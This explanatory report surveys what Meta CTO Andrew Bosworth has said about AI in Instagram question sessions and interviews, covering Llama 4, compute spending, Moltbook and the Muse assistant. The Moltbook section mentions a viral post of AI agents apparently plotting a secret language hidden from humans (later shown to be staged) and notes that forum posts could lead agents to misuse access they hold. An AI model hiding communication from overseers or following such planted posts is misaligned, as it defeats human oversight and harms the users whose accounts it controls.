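# Andrew Bosworth's Instagram question sessions and interviews on AI

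## What are Bosworth's Instagram sessions and interviews, and how good is the record of them?

Andrew Bosworth, known as Boz, is the chief technology officer (CTO) of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He also heads Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and other wearable devices. Roughly every week he answers questions from strangers on Instagram in "ask me anything" (AMA) sessions, and he also gives long interviews to podcasters and reporters. AI comes up in both. The interviews are fairly easy to check, but the Instagram sessions mostly disappear, leaving only what other people chose to write down.

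### His job, and which decisions are his

Bosworth started out in AI. He was teaching a class on it at Harvard when he met Mark Zuckerberg, then an undergraduate, according to Semafor's *Meta's CTO on how the generative AI craze has spurred the company* (2023). After nearly two years at Microsoft, he joined Facebook in 2006, when it had 5 million users. Meta's official biography, *Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, describes him as about the tenth engineer there, and an alumni profile by Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, places him among the first dozen. He built the original News Feed, the running stream of friends' posts, and helped invent Messenger and Groups. He later ran the advertising products for five years, while their annual revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion. In 2017 he set up what is now Reality Labs, and in 2022 he became CTO.

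Bosworth was blunt before people who follow AI took an interest in him. When Facebook announced his promotion, Fortune (2021) reminded readers of an internal memo, leaked in 2018, that defended growth almost regardless of the harm it caused. "Maybe it costs someone a life by exposing someone to bullies," he wrote, before arguing that the good connections outweighed the bad.

Bosworth's title of CTO suggests more control over Meta's AI than he has. In late 2021 The Verge's interview show Decoder said the new post would add artificial intelligence to his responsibilities. By 2026 Meta's models came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit of chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, and Zuckerberg was making the big bets on computing power. Zuckerberg and Wang described one such bet in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview about Meta's new model. Zuckerberg recalled asking, "Alex,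 are you sure this is going to work?" as he prepared to commit $100 billion or perhaps $200 billion before they had seen the models the money was meant to pay for.

Bosworth makes decisions about the glasses and headsets on which people use Meta's AI. Since 2026 he has also led the Agent Transformation Accelerator, a group that brings AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) into the work of Meta's own staff. His role overlaps somewhat with Wang's, since the group is also meant to speed up improvements to the core models. Bosworth is explaining his own choices when he discusses glasses or how Meta's engineers use agents, but when he discusses the models and the spending he is explaining his colleagues' choices, though he is very well placed to do so.

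### How an Instagram session works

The sessions use Instagram's "questions" sticker, which launched in July 2018. As Gray (2018) explained in *Instagram's Questions Sticker Lets Story-Watchers Ask You Anything*, the account holder puts the sticker on a photo or video in Stories, the part of the app for short-lived posts. Viewers can type in questions, and the account holder answers in later posts that everyone can see. Stories vanish after 24 hours unless their owner saves them to the profile.

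Bosworth receives the questions privately and publishes only the ones he chooses to answer, so outsiders can't tell which he skipped. But he doesn't limit himself to friendly ones. UploadVR reported that he answered a question about whether VR was dead for Meta, after the company confirmed it was moving some investment from the metaverse (its project for shared virtual worlds) toward AI glasses. In July 2023, someone asked whether the word "metaverse" had done more harm than good, and he replied that the term was fine but that Meta hadn't yet fully defined it. A short item in The Verge, *Did the term Metaverse do more harm than good?*, records that exchange and dates the session to a Thursday evening.

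The best picture of a whole session comes from the company itself. Facebook (2020) published written highlights of the AMA of 15 October 2020, with 25 questions and answers. Most of the questions seem to have come from people who owned one of Meta's headsets or were thinking of buying one. They asked which game to get first, when a faster screen mode would arrive, and why the new model was white. Someone also asked about the food in the company cafés. Most of the answers are two or three sentences long. Bosworth's longest answer was to a complaint that people were losing the use of their headsets because Facebook had banned their accounts. He defended the account requirement and said his team was following up on every case.

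Only one of the 25 touches on AI. Asked two years before ChatGPT's release which emerging technology excited him most, Bosworth first wished for wireless power, then said that we "still have not even scratched the surface of what AI can do".

At least four of Bosworth's AMA answers on AI survive in published form, which is few given that he has held these sessions since at least 2020. The earliest is the October 2020 remark. The next dates from September 2025, after a demonstration of Meta's smart glasses failed on stage at Connect, the company's annual conference. The other two are from 2026. One is about Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and the other is about how a student can get into technology.

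The 2025 answer is the most technical of them. A chef wearing the glasses had asked Live AI, a mode in which the assistant continuously sees what the wearer sees, how to start making a sauce. It kept telling him that he had already combined the base ingredients. Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi, but Bosworth gave a different explanation on Instagram, reported in UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025). He said the chef's spoken command went out over the venue's speakers and switched on Live AI in every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed all Live AI traffic on its campus to a development server to protect the demonstration, and the sudden load overwhelmed the server.

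An overloaded server would explain silence or delay, but UploadVR questioned why it would make the assistant repeat a wrong answer about ingredients. The site guessed that either the failing server was sending out stored replies from a rehearsal or Meta had partly faked the demonstration. Bosworth's explanation doesn't settle which.

In April 2026, a college freshman asked Bosworth what it takes to break into technology. He replied, "You should just constantly be building," according to The Times of India's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth to engineers and college graduates*. He reasoned that practice gives a student the best chance of having whatever skills turn out to matter. For software, he recommended "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI tool write it. For hardware, he suggested starting with the Raspberry Pi and Arduino, cheap boards for home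 electronics projects, and then moving on to printed circuit boards. This is sensible advice about how to learn, but it doesn't address whether companies will still hire beginners when AI tools write the code, which a freshman in 2026 might well have worried about.

### The Moltbook answer

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It looks like Reddit, but only AI agents are meant to post, comment and vote. Each agent's human owner vouches for it, and people may read the site. Moltbook became famous within weeks. In one of its most viral posts, an agent appeared to be rallying the others to develop a secret language that humans could not follow. A cryptocurrency launched alongside the site rose by more than 1,800% in a day.

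Bosworth was not impressed by the bots in his February AMA. He said they were "trained on thousands of pieces of content written by humans", so nobody should be surprised that "they talk like us". These quotes come from Telecomlive's *Meta's CTO*, a short item that credits Business Insider.

("Thousands" is far too low. The training data for a large language model runs to billions of documents. He was speaking off the cuff.)

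The argument itself is good. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. When several models post on a forum, each receives a forum thread as its input, so it produces the kind of thing people write in forum threads. People have long written about machines that conspire in secret. An agent that proposes a secret language is therefore doing roughly what we would expect from its training, and the proposal is weak evidence that the agent wants anything.

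Bosworth did find it funny that humans had got onto the site by posing as bots. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, an AI assistant had written nearly all of the site's code, and the security was so poor that anyone with basic technical knowledge could impersonate an agent. Human users had staged the post about the secret language, the episode that frightened people most, so the explanation was even more mundane than the one Bosworth gave. Moltbook introduced a test to keep humans out that same month.

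His argument about what agents say to each other leaves out that they can also act, since an owner may have given an agent access to email, files or a payment account. If a forum post can lead an agent to misuse that access, it makes little difference that the post imitates human prose.

On 10 March 2026 Meta said that it was buying Moltbook, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The purchase only slightly contradicts Bosworth's earlier remarks, though it looks awkward for him. He had called the agents' conversation unsurprising, but he hadn't called a network for agents worthless. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, also joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is Wang's organisation.

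### The main interviews

The long interviews carry most of what Bosworth has said about AI, and these are the ones that matter most:

- Late 2021, The Verge: Alex Heath interviewed him for Decoder about Facebook's change of name to Meta, the metaverse and how anyone would moderate it. People sometimes cite this as an AI interview. It is not one.
- December 2023, The Verge again: this time the subject was AI.
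- 20 December 2023, Semafor: how generative AI was changing Meta's plans, headsets and glasses included.
- March 2024, Lenny's Newsletter: a podcast on his career, the building of News Feed and how he manages people.
- 2024, the investor and writer Matthew Ball: Ball, in *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse*, covered virtual and augmented reality, AI, and how long Meta could go on spending billions before seeing a return.
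- September 2024, the business newsletter Stratechery: Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024) is mainly about Orion, a pair of augmented-reality glasses that Meta showed but did not sell.
- January 2026, the newsletter Sources: Sources' *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model* comes from a conversation before a live audience in Davos, during the World Economic Forum.
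- July 2026, Big Technology Podcast: Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, asked him about Meta's models and its chances against its rivals.
- September 2026, a VR blogger at that year's Connect: Skarredghost (2026), in *My exciting and embarrassing interview with Boz*, warns readers at the start not to expect secret revelations.
- September 2026, a podcast interview on open source, AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and the dangers of AI.

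He has also appeared on CNBC and on the podcast Possible. He normally asks the questions on his own podcast, Boz To The Future, but Ball interviewed him in a bonus episode.

### How far to trust each kind of record

A full recording is the best record because it keeps the question, the tone of voice and the hesitations. Some recordings are behind a paywall, such as the full Davos conversation, which Sources reserves for paying subscribers. A recording also proves only that a person said something, not that it was true. Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi on camera in front of a live audience, and according to Bosworth's later account he was wrong.

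Edited transcripts come next. Decoder edited its 2021 transcript lightly "for clarity", and Kantrowitz edited his "for length and clarity". They are reliable on what Bosworth argued but less so on how sure he sounded, since editors tend to trim phrases like "maybe" and "I think", and cutting for length can remove a qualification he made a minute later.

Machine transcripts need more care because the software often confuses speakers. The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI says on its page *Andrew Bosworth* that both AI and human reviewers have confirmed each speaker's identity, but the attributions are still worth checking against the audio. Interviewers often put other people's objections to Bosworth. One host suggested that perhaps nobody needs AI glasses, because a phone will do. If a transcript attributed that remark to Bosworth, the head of Reality Labs would appear to be rejecting his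 own product.

Nearly all the AMA answers on AI come to us as single quotations in news stories. Such quotations are usually accurate, but they leave out the context. Telecomlive, for example, prints two sentences of the Moltbook answer without the question. It took the story from Business Insider, so its version is at least two steps removed from Instagram.

Where several outlets covered the same session, a reader can compare their reports. On the failed demonstration, TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* led with Bosworth's joke, a reference to attacks that knock out a server by flooding it with requests. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* reported his point that the demonstration had failed but the product had not. UploadVR explained how the failure happened, pointed out a gap in that explanation, and quoted at length his defence of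 doing live demonstrations. All three reports are fair, but someone who read only TechRadar's would have learned little beyond the joke.

The choice of what to quote also biases the record. UploadVR writes for headset owners, so it quotes answers about headsets, while general news outlets quote career advice and put-downs. Neither would be very interested in a careful answer about, for example, how Meta trains its models, so if Bosworth has given one on Instagram, it may be lost.

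Bosworth's remarks to Meta staff sometimes reach the press, where they are easy to mistake for his public AMA answers. In August 2026 he told employees that they should use the time AI saves them to build more products, not to take more holiday, and called the question "very dumb", according to Stan (2026), in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*. Bosworth has criticized this kind of evidence. In 2021 he told Decoder that the Facebook Papers, a large leak of internal documents, "don't tell a particularly objective story". In 2025, when an AMA viewer raised a leaked memo in which he had wondered whether Reality Labs would prove "a legendary misadventure", he answered that leaked documents lose their context, UploadVR reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that a memo meant to motivate a division reads differently to people outside it. An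 Instagram answer also loses its context once the question has disappeared.

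## What has Bosworth said about computing power and Meta's position against OpenAI and Google?

Bosworth readily admits that Meta fell behind in AI. His explanations have changed over the years, as have his reasons for thinking Meta can catch up, so the order of his statements matters.

### Caught by surprise in 2023

A year after ChatGPT came out, Bosworth told Semafor that Meta had known for three or four years that large language models were a big deal, but that the models "still felt like infrastructure". Before that, work on AI had brought gains of perhaps half a percent a year. "For all of that belief, it still snuck up on us," he said.

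Bosworth didn't sound very worried about the competition. The interviewer asked about Mixtral, a new open model from Mistral, a French company whose team had built Llama. Bosworth didn't see it as a threat. Meta let other people download Llama, so it wasn't trying to keep the technology to itself, and if somebody else's open model won, he said, "your punishment is you get to use a better model". He was also relaxed about hiring, saying that so many people were moving into the field that the companies were "not competing for a fixed sum".

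In the same interview he said that language models couldn't reason or plan and weren't on a path to doing so, and that making them bigger was already bringing diminishing returns. These answers look worse in hindsight. Mixtral used a technique called mixture of experts, and when Bosworth explained in 2026 why Llama 4 had fallen behind, he named two techniques, mixture of experts and reasoning.

### Google, Llama 4 and the fight over staff in 2025

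Zuckerberg was still confident in January 2025. Discussing Meta's quarterly results, he said that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" and that the reasoning models were "looking good too" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In a 26 March 2025 episode of the podcast Possible, Bosworth doubted that Google would undercut its own search business, according to Metacast's *Andrew Bosworth on AI, wearables, and mixed reality* (2025). Google earns much of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves fewer places for them. Established companies often hesitate in this position, but Google hesitated less than Bosworth expected. Within months it was offering a conversational AI mode inside Search, and in October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, said that the separate Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

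Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) calls its reception lukewarm. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* quotes press reports that critics accused Meta of gaming a leaderboard to make the model look better than it was, and that the company delayed its flagship model.

Zuckerberg then tried to recruit new people, many of whom worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. On CNBC in June, Bosworth replied that OpenAI was making counter-offers to the people Meta was recruiting. At a staff meeting whose contents leaked, he said, "Sam is just being dishonest here," according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. He complained that Altman made it sound as if everybody was getting such an offer, and said,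 "the market's hot. It's not that hot." This doesn't rule out that a few people did get one. He told the same meeting that Altman's counter-offers were "creating a small market" for the few people who might lead Meta's AI work, whereas in 2023 he had thought there was plenty of talent to go round.

Altman had said he was "really happy" that none of OpenAI's best people had gone to Meta. By the end of the month, Meta had signed Trapit Bansal and then four more OpenAI researchers. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported the four later hires. Outsiders can't easily say who OpenAI's best people were, but Meta made one of the four, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new lab.

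Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work around that lab at the end of June. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) describes this as a bet on unlimited capital, top talent and raw computing power. To get Wang to lead the lab, Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI.

### Why Llama 4 fell behind

Bosworth gave his first public verdict on Llama 4 at Davos in January 2026. He told Alex Heath of Sources that the model had disappointed him, since it "wasn't amazing at anything" and lacked a viewpoint of its own (Gairola, 2026, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*). These criticisms don't explain how a company with Meta's money came to build such a model.

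He explained this six months later, in his interview with Kantrowitz. He described an AI lab as doing three kinds of work at once. Some people build the current base model, others improve it step by step, and a third group tries entirely new strategies, which he calls "pathfinding". To make Llama 3 as good as possible, Meta put everything it had into it, including the work meant for later models. Llama 3 did well, so nobody noticed the harm to later models. When Meta started on Llama 4, it had no new strategies ready, while the other labs did. He said Meta had "unwittingly killed the pipeline" and admitted that they "weren't focused enough on it".

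For reasoning, one of the two techniques he mentioned, developers train a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. They typically give it problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reward correct answers, so that it learns which kinds of intermediate steps help. The model then uses more compute on each question and does much better on hard ones.

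A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them will process the token. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are used for any one token. The developer gets much of the ability of a large model at closer to the running cost of a small one. Llama 4 did use mixture of experts, so when Bosworth says that Meta was "behind on" it, he must mean that Meta adopted it late or did it less well.

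Bosworth's account makes the failure sound more like an accident than it was. Llama 4 came out sixteen months after Mixtral and seven months after OpenAI showed the public its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Meta had some warning from outside, even if its own pipeline was empty. The account also leaves out the leaderboard. But his description of how a lab can damage its next model by rushing the current one is believable, and it is more specific than executives usually are about a failure.

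According to Bosworth, the disappointment led Zuckerberg to see AI as "foundational to the entire company" rather than as one of Meta's many bets. Zuckerberg went into "founder mode", a Silicon Valley phrase for a founder who takes personal charge of the details, and concentrated on getting compute and researchers. Bosworth admires this, but Gairola also mentions reports from December 2025 that Wang felt "suffocated" by Zuckerberg's oversight and thought it was slowing the work. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, worried that Wang was "inexperienced" and didn't fully understand how top research teams work.

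### Why he wants many models instead of one

Bosworth told Kantrowitz, "I really believe in scaling laws". These are observed patterns in how models improve as developers train them with more compute. Researchers usually describe them with a power law, in which the part of a model's error that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If that power were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of this error, and another tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what remained. The same curve therefore shows both steady progress and diminishing returns, so Bosworth's remarks of 2023 and 2026 can both be true, though his emphasis has changed. In 2023 he cited diminishing returns when explaining why anxiety about language models was misplaced, and in 2026 he cited scaling to say that raw intelligence would keep growing.

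Bosworth doesn't think everyone should always use the biggest model, because "human tasks don't have infinite intelligence demands." He thinks the era of the single model that does everything ended around the launch of Llama 3, and users now increasingly work through a "harness", a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex that can send each job to a suitable model. He thinks a developer should build one very capable, expensive model, distill it into smaller ones (train them on its outputs), and use the expensive one only when a task needs it.

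Using a cheap model for most tasks can save money even if an expensive model has to redo some of them. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, and the expensive model costs 10 units per task while the cheap one costs 1. Using the expensive model for everything costs 1,000 units. If the cheap model handles 90 of the tasks, the total is 90 × 1 plus 10 × 10, or 190 units. If it fails at 18 of those 90 and the expensive model redoes them, the total is 370 units.

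This assumes that somebody notices the failures. It also assumes that easy tasks stay separate, but an agent doing a long job has to string many of them together. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so about 90% of the time. So a better model can be worth using even when every step is easy. Since Meta's plan is to build agents for ordinary people, Bosworth may be underestimating how often those people will need the expensive model.

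### Why Meta rents its rivals' models

When Kantrowitz asked whether Meta would rent a model from a competitor, as Apple had done with Google's Gemini, Bosworth said it already did. Meta's developers use models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alongside its own, and he saw "no reason not to". He expects people will soon care as little about which model they use as about which database a website runs on.

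Bosworth thinks Meta has reason to spend heavily on building its own model, even if models are becoming interchangeable, because it gives the company bargaining power. He said a competitive model of one's own "creates a real backstop on how much rent somebody can charge you". For example, if a rented model's work on some task were worth 10 units to Meta, and Meta's own model could do work worth 8 at a running cost of 1, using its own model would leave Meta 7 units ahead. Meta therefore shouldn't pay a supplier more than 3. Without its own model, it might have to pay almost 10.

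The argument is sound, but competition among three suppliers who want Meta's business already keeps prices down. The extra protection matters most if they all raise prices together or someday prefer not to supply a competitor. It is hard to judge from outside whether that protection is worth tens of billions of dollars. Kantrowitz pointed out that Apple's deal with Google had cost about a billion. Bosworth answered that he hadn't yet tried the result and didn't know whether Apple had a broader vision for it.

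### The limits on employees' AI use

Meta's employees had by then shown how large an AI bill can get. The company had made "AI-driven impact" a "core expectation" for 2026, and an internal dashboard ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reported that some employees kept agents running for hours to climb the ranking. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. Neither Bosworth nor Zuckerberg made the top 250. At $5 per million tokens, the price Fortune used for one of Anthropic's models, the top user's tokens would cost about $1.4 million and all employees' tokens about $300 million. Meta probably paid less than that for many of the tokens. The employee who ran the dashboard took it down in April, voluntarily according to Meta.

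On 9 June Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that it would rein in internal AI use, as The Information (2026) first reported. According to The Decoder, the company expected this use to cost billions of dollars in 2026 and planned a central dashboard called AI Gateway, automatic alerts for unusual spending, and token budgets from 2027.

Bosworth doesn't seem to have written this memo, though some commentators have said he did. The Information attributes it to the company but ran his picture with the story, which may have caused the confusion. In his own memo on the subject, from April, Bosworth wrote that "nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them" and argued that token use alone doesn't measure impact, as The State of AI reports. He had also publicly cheered on heavy use of AI that spring, so he didn't consistently favor thrift. But he did warn staff about the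 waste two months before the company planned limits.

The June plan also bears on his case for renting. Meta wants its engineers to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, which was their main coding tool, and more on an in-house assistant called MetaCode, though they can still use outside models, according to 卜's article *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. This is roughly how Bosworth's backstop should work, since Meta is moving work to its own tools when renting gets too expensive. But it also means Meta already had a reason not to rent a month before he told Kantrowitz there was none.

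### Do rivals have only one of the four pieces?

Bosworth thinks a company needs a model, a product, distribution and a good consumer experience to win. He told Kantrowitz that Meta's advantage is having all four, while most of its competitors, "whether it's Apple, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google", have only one.

This is the weakest claim in the interview. Google has a leading model, a billion people using its Gemini app, and Search and Android to promote the app to more. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a number that would be hard to reach without a product and an experience that people like. User numbers don't measure the quality of an experience, and OpenAI has no phone operating system or social network to spread ChatGPT. Even so, each company has more than one of the four. The description fits Anthropic better because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

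Muse Spark was the newest model Meta had released as of July 2026. In the fuller transcript *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), Bosworth says of it, "It's not our frontier model". Kantrowitz's edited version omits the remark.

### The new models and what they cost

At a press briefing in Davos in January, Bosworth called the new lab's first models "very good" and said the team was "six months into the work, not quite even", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* (2026). He told Heath that the first feedback from inside Meta was "tremendous". Muse Spark followed in April. Evans (2026), a technology analyst's newsletter, covered it as the fourth story of the week, under the heading "Meta gets back into the game". An improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, came out on the day Kantrowitz published his interview, and Meta presented it as competitive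 on leading benchmarks and cheaper than its rivals.

Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and former Facebook executive, told Axios (2026) in June that Meta had "profoundly failed" in the AI race. In 2022, he had said Meta was well placed because it knew so much about its users. Bosworth still makes nearly the same argument, although Meta fell behind despite having this advantage all along.

In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's lab that it calls frontier-class. If Meta's own description is accurate, the company has the frontier model it lacked, only three months after Bosworth said he was confident it would build one.

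Meta spent heavily on infrastructure well before its models arrived. Bosworth called 2025 a "tremendously chaotic year" of building infrastructure and buying power, Storyboard18 reported, and Meta's capital spending that year was $72.2 billion. In January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a top-level organization to secure computing power, which Goldman (2026) took as a sign that Meta did not intend to fall behind in data centres. By October the company had passed five gigawatts of AI infrastructure, according to Cheeky Pint, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Meta now expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026, nearly twice as much as the year before.

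This is consistent with Bosworth's view that cheap models will do most of the work. Somebody has to train the expensive model before anyone can distill it, and if cheap models make AI useful to billions of people, total compute can rise even as the cost of each task falls. In the example above, ten times as many tasks would cost 1,900 units, almost double the original cost.

Investors have still been uneasy. They "flinched at each increase" in the forecast, in Witman's words, and they remember the tens of billions that Zuckerberg put into the metaverse. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, seems to have shared some of their anxiety. Wang recalled that she repeatedly took him aside at the end of 2025 to say that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", but that if the model was good, "it's all good".

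Bosworth answered the doubters in January by saying that the investments were starting to pay off. His argument in July is less reassuring to them than Li's was. He told Kantrowitz that "the model itself isn't the value" and that even a state-of-the-art one "doesn't mean you win". If he is right, Muse Wonder could be as good as Meta says and the spending could still fail to pay off, because the return depends on whether people want the products Meta builds with it.

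## What does Bosworth say Meta's AI products are for?

Bosworth wants people to be able to tell a computer what they are trying to do and leave the steps to it. He first made this case about smart glasses, but by September 2026 he was making it mostly about Muse, Meta's new personal assistant.

### From commands to intentions

People operate most computers by what interface designers call direct manipulation, which means pointing at things on a screen and pressing, dragging or opening them. On a podcast in September 2026, Bosworth traced this to the graphical interface that Xerox's research centre, PARC, built for its Alto computer, and complained that it makes people adapt to the machine. If you try to close a window and miss the X by one pixel, nothing happens, though a baby looking at the screen could tell what you wanted. He expects interfaces to develop as programming did, from machine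 code to assembly language and then to Python. According to 张's *Meta CTO解释Muse*, a Chinese report of the podcast, he argued that English is becoming the next programming language.

Meta designed its Ray-Ban glasses for photos, calls, music and live video, and added an AI assistant late. In The Verge's December 2023 interview, *Where Meta is going next with AI and AR*, Bosworth said the assistant "might actually be the best feature of these glasses". He had assumed that glasses with a display would mostly show messages and photos, but now thought they would show the assistant's answers. He also said that a good assistant has to build a history with its user, whether they type on WhatsApp or talk to the glasses.

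By April 2025 he was questioning whether people should have to choose an app before asking for what they want. *What Comes After Mobile?* (George and Bosworth, 2025), a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, uses the example of someone who wants to hear a song. Today that person first has to choose between Spotify and Tidal. Bosworth would rather name the song and let the AI find a service that has it. When the AI can't do something, its maker could tell developers how many people ask for it each day, which would give them a reason to build it. He expected established companies to dislike this because they would have to compete more on price and could rely less on their brands.

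Bosworth's best-known example came in July 2026, when he asked Kantrowitz, "why does my toaster need an app?" He refuses to install the app. He eats the same toast every day and just wants to tell an agent to make it.

The toaster is a weak example, though, because someone who always wants the same toast can set a dial once, and no machine has to work out what they intend. Kantrowitz gave a better example. He would like to say, in the middle of a run, "find me a 5K in my area this weekend and sign me up". Bosworth agreed, and added that the assistant should ideally already know that Kantrowitz was training and what for.

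The race example also shows that mistakes are easier to correct with exact commands. If you miss the X that closes a window, the window stays open and you try again. An agent that misunderstands you may enter you in the wrong race and pay the fee. It can ask before it acts, but each question makes it less convenient. Bosworth conceded in 2025 that AI was "not yet a control interface" and that he couldn't reliably operate his machine with it.

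He also saw that an assistant that chooses which music service to use has power over those services. He told George that users would have to trust that AI companies are "not bought and paid for on the backend", and cited web search, now crowded with paid placements, as a warning. Meta faces this problem with Muse. Sources reported that Zuckerberg plans to take a small cut of the transactions Muse carries out, and that the businesses involved may pay it. Meta would then earn more when Muse steers people toward buying something, and if some sellers paid more than others, it would earn more by steering people to them.

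### Glasses, and then robots

Kantrowitz asked why anyone needs AI glasses when a phone will do. Bosworth said Meta had started from the same question and asked what people would like to use without taking their phone out of a pocket. The first answers were a camera and audio. AI has since made simple glasses much more useful, so he no longer thinks they must become a complete computer with a display. Some can just pass information to and from the phone.

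He describes all this as raising the "bit rate" between people and machines. Autocorrect does it a little, and so do QR codes, which spare people from typing a web address. He doesn't regard this as merging with AI and still wants "a very clear separation".

Meta also has a commercial reason to want its own devices. In 2023 Bosworth complained that phones were "locked down", so nobody could reach Meta's assistant through Apple's AirPods or Google's Pixel Buds. Meta's assistant is the default on its own glasses.

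At the September 2026 Connect conference, Bosworth demonstrated VR glasses with an assistant built into the operating system and described an agent that coaches a player through mahjong turn by turn (*Andrew Bosworth*). Meta is also bringing Muse to its Ray-Ban glasses, so that wearers can give it a task to carry out in the background. Parekh (2026), in the technology business newsletter *AI*, still called the smart glasses a "Science Project".

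Bosworth takes the social risk seriously. In 2025 he imagined meeting George again in two years, having forgotten his name, and asked whether his glasses should be allowed to recognize George's face and tell him. A person with a better memory would know the name already. He didn't answer, but said privacy questions like this "could derail everything". He thinks public opposition derailed nuclear power after the industry ignored people's concerns. One of Meta's responses has been to sell glasses without cameras, as Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) noted. This removes the problem for bystanders, but an assistant in those glasses can't see what the wearer sees, which was a large part of the appeal.

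Meta is also working on humanoid robots. Heath reports in *Humanoid robots are Meta’s next ‘AR-size bet’* that Bosworth called them the company's next "AR size bet". Heath took this to mean that Meta would spend billions of dollars on them.

### Why his wife doesn't use the agent

In July, Kantrowitz asked why consumer AI had been so slow to take off. Bosworth answered that the people willing to "go through a bunch of hoops" for a new technology are always a small minority. Everyone else, he said, is "living their lives successfully without this tool", so a company has to show them a specific benefit before it asks them to change their habits.

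Bosworth had been experimenting with agents since December. He found them powerful but hard to build and maintain, and their behaviour drifted over time. He built one for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat, but "she never uses it," he said. Instead, she asks him to do things and he passes her requests to the agent.

This is a good explanation for agents, though not for consumer AI in general, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Bosworth allowed for this by saying that people already understood AI for search, research and funny pictures. But his story also suggests a difficulty that better design may not solve, which is that his wife already had someone who knew her well, would do what she asked and needed no setup.

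Bosworth thinks Meta will solve the problem because the company is working on it full time. He said Anthropic and, increasingly, OpenAI sell to businesses "because that's where the money is", while Meta's focus is "100% on how this helps consumers in their lives". He doesn't blame them, since they need the revenue to pay for expensive research. Meta can pay for Muse out of its advertising profits, an advantage that start-ups selling personal agents don't have.

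He also expects people to stay with an assistant once it knows them, much as they would hesitate to replace a good human assistant. This is how he can believe that models are interchangeable and still expect Meta to profit from them. A company can change the model behind an assistant without users noticing, but users who switch assistants have to wait for the new one to learn about them.

### Companions, and time for other people

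Kantrowitz suggested that AI companions might become the new social media, with people spending their time on an entity that "cares a lot about them". Bosworth said he tries not to judge how people use technology. He said some people will want an AI with a face, or twenty agents with different personalities. He wants a reliable AI and doesn't need it to seem human.

Bosworth predicted that for the overwhelming majority of people, the main benefit of AI will be "increased time for human contact with people they care about". He gave examples from his own life, saying that AI lets him spend less time at his computer and that camera glasses let him film his children without holding a phone between himself and them.

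That may be true of him, but he has a family he wants to get back to. A lonely person might well spend the spare hour talking to the AI. Bosworth granted that "the entire distribution will exist", meaning that some people will use it in almost every way imaginable, but he didn't say what Meta would do for those it harms. Muse's business model helps his case a little, because a company that charges for finished tasks has less reason to keep people talking than one that sells advertisements.

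### Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, two months after that interview. It looks like a text-message thread, and users can name their agent and give it an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it keeps working between messages. It runs at intervals to check its user's goals and continue unfinished tasks, as Zuckerberg explained in an interview covered by 龙 in *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He and two colleagues had built an early version at home from open-source tools, and decided that billions of people would want one if they didn't have to set it up themselves, which is close to Bosworth's diagnosis.

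On the September podcast, Bosworth said the industry had spent years discussing who was 10% or 20% ahead on some benchmark, which doesn't matter to most people. They care how the conversation feels and whether they trust it. So the team took a strong model and worked on its pace and tone instead of squeezing out the highest possible scores. They also added a small animated character. He said it tells newcomers something that enthusiasts take for granted, namely whether the AI is working at the moment and how to deal with it. (It sits a little awkwardly with his warning, on the same podcast, against treating AI as a person.)

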